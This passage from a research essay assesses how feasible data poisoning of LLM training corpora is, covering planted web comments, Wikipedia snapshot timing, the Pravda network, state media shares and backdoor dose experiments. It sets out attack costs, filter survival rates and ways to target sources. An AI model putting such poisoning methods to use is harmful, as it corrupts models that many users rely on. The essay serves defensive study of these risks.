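The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and the security expert Bruce Schneier have argued that cheap text changes little because disinformation has always been harder to distribute than to write. Getting people to see a lie takes accounts, followers and luck.

The Internet Research Agency's output suggests that writing was a small part of its effort during the 2016 US election. At its height, a team of 400 people was publishing almost 1,000 items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. At the agency's reported rate of five tweets an hour, five people working full time could write 1,000 tweets a week. The comparison is rough, since the items included blogs and memes, which take longer, and the team may have had other work.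 Musser also notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than producing the content.

The objection is weaker for training data, because a crawler can archive a page that no person has ever visited. The Internet Research Agency reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook through 470 pages, accounts and groups. An attacker who writes only for crawlers needs no followers and no story that people want to share, and so avoids the money that propagandists traditionally spend on winning an audience. Invented journalists like DC Weekly's would serve little purpose on such a site.

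Distributing the text still takes some effort and money. The crawler has to find the page, so a new site may need links from other pages, and a comment on an established site has to get past its moderators and spam filters. Even the small expenses exceed the price of the text. A $10-a-year domain name costs as much as about 15,000 articles from the cheapest model in the table.

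## How many false documents reach a training corpus

A false article can affect a model's training only if a crawler archives it and the developer's filters keep it. The argument's second premise is that enough articles pass both steps. Some researchers have tested this by simulating an attack and counting how many planted texts survive. Others have searched real crawls and corpora for text that propagandists published.

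### Comments on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues simulated an attacker who posts comments under articles and blog posts, which requires no website of one's own. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

**chance of inclusion = (page has comments) × (comment survives extraction) × (page survives filtering)**

The researchers examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 release and detected comments on 3.4% of them. The sample excluded sites that block the crawler, as would a corpus built from Common Crawl.

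They then replaced real comments in the saved pages with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and ran the extraction software that the Dolma 3 team used. The planted text was still there 71.9% of the time. In the remaining cases, the software had presumably discarded it along with the menus and footers.

The extracted pages next went through Dolma 3's filters. The rules on length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8% of them, the English filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of what remained, leaving 5.5% of the extracted pages. Removing duplicates made no difference. The full product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

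At that rate, an attacker who needs 250 surviving documents for a backdoor has to make roughly 190,000 attempts. In about 97% of them, the attacker finds no comment section and spends little more than the cost of loading a page. About 6,300 attempts end in a posted comment, so the attack would cost about $630 if each comment cost ten cents to post, or $6,300 if each cost a dollar.

A comment's wording hardly affects its chances of passing the filters. The researchers had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, revise comments over several rounds with feedback on earlier attempts, and the survival rate did not rise significantly. The filters score each page as a whole, and a 37-word comment is a small part of most pages. One test comment claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia, and its page scored almost 300 times the quality threshold for its topic.

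The wording of planted text matters more if the developer has a model rewrite web pages before training. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase pages that had passed the filters, 65% still contained a planted claim that one company or product was better than a rival. Only 7% still contained an odd string of letters meant to trigger a backdoor, and about 1% kept a planted run of random characters. Paraphrasing every page would therefore require about 15 times as many attempts to plant the backdoor trigger, but only about 1.5 times as many to plant a plain false claim.

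### Moderators, accounts and timing

The researchers tested posting only on their own installations of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comment systems, with its default settings. They avoided live sites because posting there could have harmed the people who run and use them. The estimate therefore does not account for moderators or spam filters. If these removed nine in ten comments before the crawler arrived, the attacker would have to post about 63,000 comments instead of 6,300.

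Many sites also require an account. In a separate count of pages with comment software, 23% accepted comments from visitors without one. If the same holds for the 3.4% in the estimate, about 0.8% of pages accept comments from anyone, or some 16 million in a release of 2.1 billion. That is enough pages for an attacker, so spam controls are a more likely obstacle. A stronger default filter in WordPress could stop most attempts at once, because so many sites run it.

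The chance could be lower still because the sampled pages had already been crawled, whereas a new comment reaches a corpus only if the crawler returns while the comment is still up. HALFLIFE does not account for this. It also relies on a single pipeline, and large laboratories' crawlers and filters may behave differently. But an attacker doesn't have to choose pages at random. Open corpora disclose their sources, which makes it easier to target sites whose pages usually survive.

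An attacker would reach 0.13% of Common Crawl only by trying every page in it. Graf and colleagues point out that this share is larger than Wikipedia's 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. But an attacker with 250 surviving comments would have about one document in every 12.6 million of Dolma 3's final mix.

### Advertisements

Anyone can buy advertisements on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. About 93% of the slots were empty, because advertisements load by script and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts.

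The researchers then reloaded 10,000 pages with a crawler that runs scripts. Most ad slots now filled, but three quarters held a separate embedded page, whose text never became part of the host page. About 6% of the slots added text to the host page. All of that text was Google's own topic suggestions or stray program code, so an advertiser could not have used it to plant anything.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

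The best-known estimate of the cost of poisoning a dataset is $60 a year, from a 2023 study of image datasets. The makers of large image datasets such as LAION-400M published lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloaded the images from the original sites. Domain names expire, so anyone who bought a lapsed one could serve different images to everyone who downloaded the dataset afterwards. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that $60 a year would have given them control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images at 0.15 cents each. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack.

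"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" also examines Wikipedia, which regularly releases copies of the whole encyclopedia. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but about a third of reversions take more than an hour. An attacker who predicted when Wikipedia's software would copy each article, and edited it just beforehand, could have got false text into an estimated 6.5% of the English edition. Among other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. These estimates ignore bans and limits on editing, which would probably have stopped anyone from editing so many articles.

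Six of the image collections now include digital fingerprints that let users reject any picture that has changed, but three collections released after the first version of the paper do not. The fingerprints also reject many harmless pictures, because a picture no longer matches once a site resizes or recompresses it. Of 2.9 million images from one 2018 collection that were still online in 2023, 1.8 million no longer matched. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues recommended copying articles in random order or holding each copy back while moderators check it. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that moderators catch from 50% to 90%.

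The $60 price does not apply to text corpora such as FineWeb, because their publishers distribute the text itself. Someone who buys a domain after the crawl can't change the existing corpus. The buyer has to wait for the next crawl and then get the false text past the filters.

### The Pravda network in Common Crawl

Attackers can also publish on their own sites, as the operators of the Pravda network do. Its sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and Telegram channels. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, named the operation Portal Kombat. According to DFRLab's *The Pravda Network*, a dashboard that tracks the sites, forensic evidence connects them to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea.

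Myth Detector's *Pravda Network* counts 5,089,708 articles from the network by 8 August 2025. ISD, a research institute that studies disinformation, counts more than 5.8 million across 87 sites since 2014. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a European language model, puts the network's output in 2024 at more than 3.6 million articles, or about 10,000 a day.

In November 2024 the Common Crawl archive held 37 pages from the Pravda network's English-language site. A year later it held roughly 40,000. DFRLab attributes the rise partly to the site's sitemap, a machine-readable list of pages that helps crawlers find every article. It also thinks Common Crawl's program had come to rank the domain as more valuable. Links from other sites may also have helped. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages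 in 44 languages.

If most of the network's articles are in English, as Myth Detector reports, Common Crawl had archived fewer than 2% of the English ones. A single release contains 2.1 billion pages, so 40,000 is about one page in 50,000.

Dolma 3's survival rates allow a rough estimate of how many of these pages might reach a finished corpus. The overall rate of 1.2% would leave 480 Pravda pages, and the rate of about 5% for texts without copies would leave 2,000. Many Pravda articles copy stories from outlets such as RT and TASS, so deduplication would probably remove many of them.

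Both estimates exceed the 250 documents in the backdoor experiment, but Pravda's operators want to change what a model tells users about Russia and Ukraine, which may take a different amount of text. DFRLab predicts that the archived pages will "almost certainly" skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. A count of archived pages doesn't justify that much confidence, especially given DFRLab's own results with other propaganda.

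### From the archive into a model

DFRLab's tests on Llama suggest that the number of archived pages does not reliably predict what a model learns. Llama could reproduce RT's article on biological laboratories but nothing from Doppelgänger's site, although Common Crawl held far more of Doppelgänger's pages. Meta's filters may be one reason. Another may be that other sites republish RT's stories, so the article may have appeared in Llama's training data far more often than the 17 archived copies suggest.

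Whether a site's text reaches a training corpus can depend on its web design, as Glassbridge shows. Google's threat researchers described Glassbridge in 2024 as a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names. Common Crawl missed the articles on the group's sites because they load by script, but the sites also carry paid press releases that need no script. Llama could reproduce the CGTN press release, as well as phone numbers and addresses from the firms' announcements. The firms presumably chose the page template for its looks, without considering how a crawler would read it.

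DFRLab could not run the same test for Pravda, because Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the network's articles existed. At least one developer, the TildeOpen team, blocked domains under EU sanctions, including Pravda's, so the archived pages did not directly enter that model's training data. The same stories could still have come in through other sites.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* reports 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl from three web addresses where anti-AI activists ran either Poison Fountain or a crawler tarpit, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Reddit users had disclosed the addresses. Only one of the tarpit pages, captured in early 2025, turned up in FineWeb. The FineWeb release that Li and colleagues describe ends in mid-2025, and Poison Fountain did not start until that December, so one in 564 does not measure the share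 of such documents that get through FineWeb's filtering.

### State media in a filtered corpus

FineWeb is a better guide to training data than Common Crawl because its pages have already passed a developer's filters. Li and colleagues searched it for state media pages using a list of 1,183 web addresses. They labeled the outlets using State Media Monitor, a database that rates government control of each one. Among state media pages in English, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

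The rise happened in two jumps with different causes. In 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled, while the number from independent outlets held steady. From late 2024, pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while those from controlled outlets changed far less. Li and colleagues attribute the second jump to publishers opting out of web crawling.

State media as a whole became a smaller part of the corpus after 2017. Multiplying its share of all pages by the controlled outlets' share of state media shows how much of the corpus the controlled outlets supplied:

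| English FineWeb | State media among all pages | Controlled outlets among state media | Controlled outlets among all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.36% | 39% | 0.14% |
| Early 2017 | 0.6% | 64% | about 0.4% |
| Mid-2025 | 0.19% | 93% | 0.18% |

By this measure, controlled outlets' share of English pages in 2025 was less than half what it was in early 2017. Their share of state media rose because independent pages disappeared even faster.

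The exact figures depend on the labels. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year, and in 2025 State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled. The agency's older pages therefore count as controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the share still rises from 33% to 82%. A government can also control an outlet whose stories are mostly accurate. The controlled group includes Al Jazeera, for example, so even 0.18% is not an estimate of how much of the corpus is false.

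### Publishers who opt out

Reputable publishers can raise the share of false text in a corpus by keeping their own pages out of it. A site can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, though crawlers are free to ignore it. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared these files on 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, as classified by the ratings organisation Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with such a file, 60% of the reputable ones asked at least one AI crawler to stay away, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites.

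The share of the reputable sites that barred Common Crawl's crawler rose from about 5% in September 2023 to 48% in May 2025. Among misinformation sites, it rose from 1% to 3%. If every site had the same number of pages and the crawler stayed off every site that barred it, these changes alone would have raised the ratio of misinformation to reputable news in new crawls by about 80%.

The actual effect on training data is probably smaller. Developers can still use old crawls, as Dolma 3 does with releases going back to 2013, and they can pay publishers for access. Misinformation sites are also less open than their robots.txt files suggest. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests under the name of Anthropic's crawler, about a quarter of the sites in each group refused to serve the page.

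### Copies on other sites

Counting pages by web address misses propaganda that other sites have copied. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for the text itself. They compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl, with 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from a Communist Party study app. According to the project's website, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, software compared five-word sequences, much as deduplication software does to find near-copies.

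The search matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news domains, so a blocklist of those domains would have missed the other 88%. Li and colleagues, who counted pages by web address, found that state media made up only 0.2% of Chinese pages in FineWeb2. The two studies used different corpora and definitions of state media, but much of the gap is probably due to other sites copying state media text.

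The share of documents that matched state text also varies widely by subject. It averages 1.64% across the whole corpus but is 24% among documents that mention the Communist Party's plenums, its main policy meetings. The higher figure probably matters more for a question about a plenum.

Commercial models have evidently learned some of this text. Waight and colleagues gave them the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. Messing, a co-author, later repeated the test on newer models, which completed substantially more.

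### Small languages

State media make up 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb2, 8.3% of the Turkmen pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. They also make up 7.7% of pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, and 6.4% in Scottish Gaelic, but all of the state media pages in those two languages come from public broadcasters independent of government control. In Russian, where there is far more other text, state media supply only 1% of pages.

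A propagandist needs far fewer pages to supply a given share of the text in a small language. The state media share of FineWeb2's Uyghur text comes to about 30,000 of roughly 166,000 pages, fewer than Common Crawl archived from Pravda's English site in a year. One English FineWeb snapshot from mid-2025 contains 197 million pages. To supply 1% of the text, a propagandist would need roughly 1,700 surviving pages in Uyghur and 2 million in that English snapshot.

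## How many false documents it takes to change a model

The argument's third premise is that a few planted documents are enough to change a model's answers. Whether this is true depends on the kind of change. A backdoor ties a behaviour to a phrase that almost nobody writes, so nothing else in the corpus trains the model against it. True text does counteract a false belief. If an attacker wants a model to give the wrong year for a bridge's opening, every page with the right year trains the model to give the right answer. "Belief" here means only that a model is more likely to give one answer than another.

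### The 250-document backdoor

Graf and colleagues start from a figure of 250 documents, which comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Their backdoor made a model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. Each planted document contained some ordinary text, the trigger and a long run of random tokens. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 of these documents in random places.

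To test the backdoor, the researchers measured the perplexity (unpredictability) of each model's output with and without the trigger. They counted a rise of 50 as noticeable damage. With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as a 600-million-parameter model trained on the standard amount of text. The 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens in all, made up 0.0035% of the smaller model's training text and 0.00016% of the larger one's. If the outcome had depended on their share of the training text, the larger model would have needed more than 20 times as many documents.

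Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They varied the planted share from 0.1% to 5%, and the number of planted examples still predicted success. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely weakened a backdoor that made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests.

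Clean text probably fails to dilute a backdoor because it never contains the trigger. Training on a page about pruning roses hardly changes how the model responds to a trigger phrase that isn't on the page.

The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while Graf and colleagues' planted comments averaged about 50. Souly and colleagues did not test documents that short. The estimate that an attacker needs to post about 6,300 comments assumes that a short comment affects a model as much as a long document. If the effect depends on the total number of tokens instead, the attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments and would have to post more than 200,000 to get them.

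Other backdoors need more than 250 documents. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, testing a backdoor that makes the model call outside software without telling the user. Here too, success depended on the number of planted examples rather than their share of the training data. No run with fewer than 750 planted examples produced the backdoor, and success became common only from about 1,000.

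In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent, a model that operates a computer, take a harmful action when it saw a trigger. They planted 2,500 documents in 100 billion tokens of pretraining text. They then gave the finished 4-billion-parameter agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if the agent took the action at least once. Even so, it succeeded on only 1.4% of prompts. With 200 times as many documents, it succeeded on 20%.

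Producing gibberish is about as simple a behaviour as a model can learn, so 250 documents is better read as a low figure than a typical one. Gibberish is also of limited use to a propagandist, who wants to change the answers to questions people ask.

### Planting a preference between two companies

Graf and colleagues tested a change closer to propaganda. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on Dolma 3 web text mixed with short planted exchanges that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They then gave each model pairs of statements that differed only in which company they praised, and recorded how often it assigned the higher probability to the statement praising the attacker's preferred company. Models trained without the planted text did so 52% to 55% of the time.

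Graf and colleagues report the dose as a share of all training tokens. Because each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, the absolute dose is easy to recover:

**planted tokens = parameters × 40 × planted share**

For the smallest model and the lowest share, the number of planted tokens is 65 million × 40 × 0.001%, or 26,000. Each cell below gives the number of planted tokens and the rise in the model's preference for the attacker's company, in percentage points, before any post-training.

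| Parameters | 0.001% planted | 0.01% planted | 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 26,000: +3.0 | 260,000: +9.5 | 2.6 million: +18.6 |
| 150 million | 60,000: +4.7 | 600,000: +16.0 | 6 million: +20.1 |
| 260 million | 104,000: +6.5 | 1.04 million: +15.1 | 10.4 million: +19.6 |
| 709 million | 284,000: +11.1 | 2.84 million: +17.6 | 28.4 million: +20.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 520,000: +11.2 | 5.2 million: +18.7 | 52 million: +19.0 |

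The effect tracks the number of planted tokens more closely than their share of the training data. Across all 15 cells, its rank correlation is 0.97 with the count and 0.89 with the share. In the 0.001% column, the effect rises from 3.0 to 11.2 points even though the share is constant. Cells with similar counts agree much better, though not perfectly. About 260,000 planted tokens moved the smallest model by 9.5 points, and 284,000 moved a model eleven times its size by 11.1, although the share was ten times lower. However, 600,000 tokens moved the 150-million-parameter model by 16.0 points, while 520,000 moved the largest by only 11.2. Above roughly 2.6 million tokens, extra planted text made little difference.

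The number of planted tokens therefore predicts the effect better than their share of the corpus does, for this belief as well as for backdoors. This is a little surprising, because the largest model's corpus was 20 times the size of the smallest's and presumably contained 20 times as much honest text about Boeing and Airbus. Perhaps little of that text states outright that one company is better than the other, so little of it directly contradicted the planted exchanges.

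At 50 tokens per exchange, 260,000 tokens is about 5,200 comments. At the survival rates in Graf and colleagues' simulation, an attacker would have to post about 130,000 comments for that many to survive. Both numbers are about 20 times what the 250-document figure implies. The researchers used only 40 different exchanges for each pair of companies, so each exchange would have appeared about 130 times at this dose. If repeated text brings diminishing returns, as the Olmo team found, 5,200 differently worded comments might have had a larger effect.

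Alber and colleagues (2025) corrupted 0.001% of the training data from the Pile, an older public corpus, with machine-written medical misinformation, a share as low as the lowest Graf and colleagues used. Harmful completions rose by 4.8%, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the study's senior researcher works, reports that standard medical benchmarks failed to detect the corrupted models. Hu and colleagues' agents also scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. A developer therefore can't rely on a drop in general ability as a warning.

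### Competition from true text

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) further trained Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on passages about 52 well-known facts, varying the share of false passages. True passages gave the right answer, and false ones gave a plausible wrong answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France. When 10% of the passages were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to 27% to 33% when half the passages were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were false.

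Here the planted text's share of all text about the same fact clearly matters. The share in Graf and colleagues' experiment was of the whole corpus, nearly all of which had nothing to do with Boeing or Citroën. The two results are compatible if the effect of planted text depends mainly on how much other text answers the same question. If so, 5,000 documents would hardly affect a model's answer about the capital of France, which very many pages give correctly, but they could make up most of the training text about a small company or a minor official.

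When true and false passages were equally common, the models in *Layer of Truth* still gave the false answer less than a third of the time. They had an advantage because they had already learned the right answers in pretraining. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, removed that advantage by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each solved once correctly and once incorrectly. When the errors were random, an 86-million-parameter model put 59% of its probability on the correct solution, measured against every error that could have occurred. When the errors all followed one false rule, the figure was 49%, about what a model would produce by copying the frequencies in its training text.

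This suggests that planted falsehoods would not cancel out, because an attacker's documents would all make the same mistake. Ordinary mistakes on the web may partly cancel out, since people get things wrong in different ways. The pattern did not always hold in the experiments. The models favored the truth over one false rule, and the smaller models did not favor the truth even over random errors.

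A claim's plausibility also matters. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents for each false claim. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the wrong temperature when writing software for an oven. Most of the planted claims survived four rounds of debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. Claims that contradicted basic science were easier to undermine. A model trained on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity applied the law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

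Churina and colleagues found that familiar, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, which seems to suggest the opposite. The difference may be due to the kind of claim. A model can call a hockey puck a ball without changing much else, whereas a new law of gravity conflicts with planetary orbits, tides and physics textbooks.

Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents, but smaller doses also have some effect. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 40 false facts had a belief rate of 8% with one document per fact and 28% with 100. Even with 500 documents per fact, read in a dedicated round of training, the rate reached only 32%.

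### Chinese state media

The first two of the six studies in Waight and colleagues' paper show that Chinese state media text gets into training data. The third tests how that text affects a model. The researchers trained Llama 2 13B further on Chinese newspaper articles scripted by the government. For comparison, they trained other copies on unscripted articles from state-controlled media, matched by topic and date, and on random Chinese web pages. All the models then went through ordinary post-training in English.

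The researchers asked 144 questions about China in Chinese and compared each answer with the original model's. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. An answer could count as more favourable than the original without being favourable overall. In one large shift, the original model said that China is an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model called it a democratic country.

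The other two corpora also made answers more favourable, though less so, which suggests that part of the change comes from training on more Chinese text of any kind. The effect was strongest in Chinese and extended to languages that share characters with it, such as Japanese. Llama 2 had been trained on relatively little Chinese, so the articles had little other Chinese text to compete with, as would be the case for planted text in any language with little training data. The researchers got similar results with Llama 3.1 but caution that they don't know how closely their set-up resembles commercial training.

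The remaining studies look for the same influence in commercial models. In the fourth, researchers asked GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and in English, and nine assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. On other subjects, they were split about evenly. The fifth study found the same tendency with questions that real users had asked.

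The sixth study covers 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. In countries where the media were less free, models described the government more favourably in the local language than in English. Waight and colleagues later replicated the fourth and sixth studies on newer models.

Larger commercial models showed a stronger pro-China lean in Chinese than smaller ones. An automated judge rated the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China in 72.6% of cases for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o, so there is no sign that the influence weakens as models get larger. But comparing languages can't separate the effect of scripted propaganda from that of censorship or the views of people who write in Chinese, and Waight and colleagues base their conclusion on all six studies together.

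These studies are the best evidence that published text can slant commercial models, but they only weakly support the premise that a *few* documents are enough. In the Chinese part of CulturaX, documents that matched state media outnumbered those from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to one. A government that controlled the country's press built up that volume over years.

### From answers to decisions

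Most of these experiments test a model on the planted claim or something close to it. In *Misinformation without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) also tested whether the falsehood affects decisions that depend on it. They trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. In direct tests, the models preferred the false capital to the true one 95.8% to 100% of the time.

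The decision was a game in which a simple program had to pick a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" The program picked the planted city only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with the misled models than with models trained on true statements in the same way. The program can tolerate one wrong answer, but that doesn't fully explain why the increase was so small. On single questions that separated the true city from the planted one, the smallest misled model's answers favoured the planted city only 42% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for models trained on true statements.

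The program's accuracy fell by more, between 3.3 and 26.4 points. Some of the model's answers were consistent with the true capital and others with the false one, and together they could point to a third city. The planted text is therefore much less effective at getting users to act on one particular falsehood than the direct answers suggest, but more effective at making the model wrong.

In other cases, the direct question missed damage that appeared in the games. With 500 statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, so a developer who asked only the direct question would have judged those facts unharmed. But the same 15 facts accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the program switched from the right city to the planted one.

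Tian and Rizoiu then tested real misinformation about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police in New South Wales had taken legal action against 183 people for fire-related matters and charged 24 over fires they were alleged to have lit deliberately, but Facebook posts put the number arrested for arson at more than 180. The researchers trained a model on 100 passages from the posts, mixed with other text, and asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings. Arson arrests appeared as fact in 15 of its 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts.

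Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183. In a further test, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately. When the passages mentioned arrests for arson but gave the correct number, 24, 58% of answers still repeated the arson claim. A check for the false number would miss many such answers, since the model can repeat the claim without it.

Although there were only 100 passages, they made up 1.76% of the text in that round of training. The same share of a 5.9-trillion-token pretraining corpus, like Olmo 3's, would be about 100 billion tokens.

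### What later training undoes

More training on clean text sometimes weakens a planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch languages, and its success rate fell slowly as training continued without planted text. But in one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, the number of answers giving a false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165 after 2,048 further updates on text that never mentioned the affected countries.

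Post-training has stronger but more varied effects. In Graf and colleagues' models, fine-tuning on ordinary chat and safety examples removed most of the planted preference, especially in larger models. At the highest dose, the 65-million-parameter model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept 2.6 of 19.0. Planted exchanges without labels such as "User" and "Assistant", which are harder for a filter to spot, left no measurable effect in the largest model. Each score is based on 20 test pairs per rivalry, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

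Hu and colleagues found, however, that their backdoor persisted through post-training. With an ordinary phrase as the trigger and 0.1% of the corpus planted, the backdoor's success rate in a 4-billion-parameter agent was 92.0% after the first stage of post-training and 92.7% after the last. The rate was lower in smaller models, at 51.9% with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% with 0.6 billion. But *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor, planted during fine-tuning, that clean preference training deactivated.

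Later training may mainly undo the planted behavior that its own examples cover, which would explain these results. Chat examples may well teach a model to compare companies even-handedly, and the preference training in the last case dealt with harmful requests, which were also the backdoor's subject. Hu and colleagues' clean examples never contained the trigger. Waight and colleagues' post-training was in English, and the slant in Chinese survived it. However, none of the studies tested this explanation, and they differ in many other ways.

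Tian and Rizoiu tried to correct their models by training them on true statements about the capitals. The corrected models preferred the right city in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but their accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from random guessing. Models that had never seen the false statements reached 88.4% after the same training.

This failure may be specific to the experiment's set-up. The corrected models rarely led the program to the planted city; their yes-or-no answers had become almost random. In this version of the experiment, false statements had replaced the true ones. When the researchers instead added false statements alongside true ones, as someone planting text on the web would, accuracy after correction was 82.7%, sometimes higher and sometimes lower than that of clean models.

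These experiments show that correction and even routine post-training can restore most direct answers, which for such answers counts against DFRLab's view that only full retraining works. A developer can also check a model's output. Alber and colleagues compared answers with a database of medical relationships and caught 91.9% of the harmful ones, although about one in five of the answers they flagged was harmless. *Layer of Truth* reports that copying internal activity from a clean version of a model into the altered one restored up to 56.8% of the changed answers, but a developer who has a clean version could simply use that.

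A fully retrained model will learn the same falsehood unless the developer first finds and removes the planted documents. Correction also requires knowing which claim is false, so the hardest case for either remedy is a backdoor or false claim that nobody has noticed.

### Small models and late doses

The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch was trained on 260 billion tokens. Reflection's Beam model was trained on about 90 times as many. In that corpus, 250 of their planted documents would make up fewer than two tokens in every 100 million. The number of documents needed stayed constant over a 20-fold increase in training text, which is good reason to expect it to hold for somewhat larger corpora, but the experiments don't show that it holds over another 90-fold increase. The evidence on false beliefs from full pretraining runs is more limited, because the largest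 model Graf and colleagues trained had 1.3 billion parameters.

The belief experiments on larger models, by Slocum, Waight, and Tian and Rizoiu, all start from a finished model and train it further, so the planted text comes last and in concentrated form. In ordinary pretraining, it would be scattered among trillions of tokens and followed by a midtraining stage on cleaner text. Counts from continued training, such as the 6,400 newspaper articles, therefore probably understate how many documents an attacker would need to plant in a pretraining corpus.

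Larger models may be easier to attack, because they learn more from each example. Hu and colleagues' backdoor grew stronger with model size, and Waight and colleagues found that the slant was stronger in the larger commercial models. But the preferences that Graf and colleagues planted faded most after post-training in the largest models they trained. These experiments don't settle whether planting a false belief in a model of commercial size takes hundreds of documents or hundreds of thousands.

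## What attackers stand to gain

The argument's fourth premise is that someone has enough to gain from changing a model's answers to try it. Governments, companies and hobbyists have all tried, and some have spent millions. But most of the documented spending has gone into pages that chatbots find by searching the web. Those pages can affect answers within a day, while text planted in training data takes months.

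### Expected gain

An attack is worth making if its expected gain exceeds its cost. The expected gain is:

**q × k × B × m**

B is what the changed answers are worth to the attacker each month, m is the number of months they last, and q is the chance that the attack works. The final factor, k, is the share of the value that remains after the wait for the attack to take effect, so k is 1 if the effect is immediate.

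Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mattress company would earn an extra $5,000 a month if chatbots recommended its product. Planting text in training data has a 5% chance of working. The company waits a year, by which time half the value is gone because rivals have brought out new models, and the effect then lasts 12 months. The expected gain is 0.05 × 0.5 × $5,000 × 12, or $1,500. A page aimed at retrieval has a 30% chance of working and works at once, but a search engine demotes it after a month, so its expected gain is also $1,500. If the search engine took six months to demote the page, the expected gain would be $9,000, and if it took a week, about $375.

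An attacker who targets training can only guess at q, because the leading laboratories don't disclose what their filters reject and post-training may remove a planted preference even if the text gets through. The wait (almost a year for Dolma 3's web text) also makes k small for anything tied to an election or a product launch.

Attackers also have trouble measuring the result. If a new model repeats the planted claim, the claim may have come from another site or be a hallucination, and the attacker has no copy trained without the planted text for comparison. Each attempt takes months, so the attacker learns little from failures. DFRLab concludes that the success of such efforts varies greatly and often depends on chance.

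An attacker who targets retrieval can publish a page, ask a chatbot about it the next day, and revise the page if the chatbot ignores it. But the chatbot's operator can block the site. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, argues that blocking is a weak remedy against a network that keeps adding domains and copies its stories from elsewhere. Still, the attacker loses whatever standing each blocked domain had with search engines.

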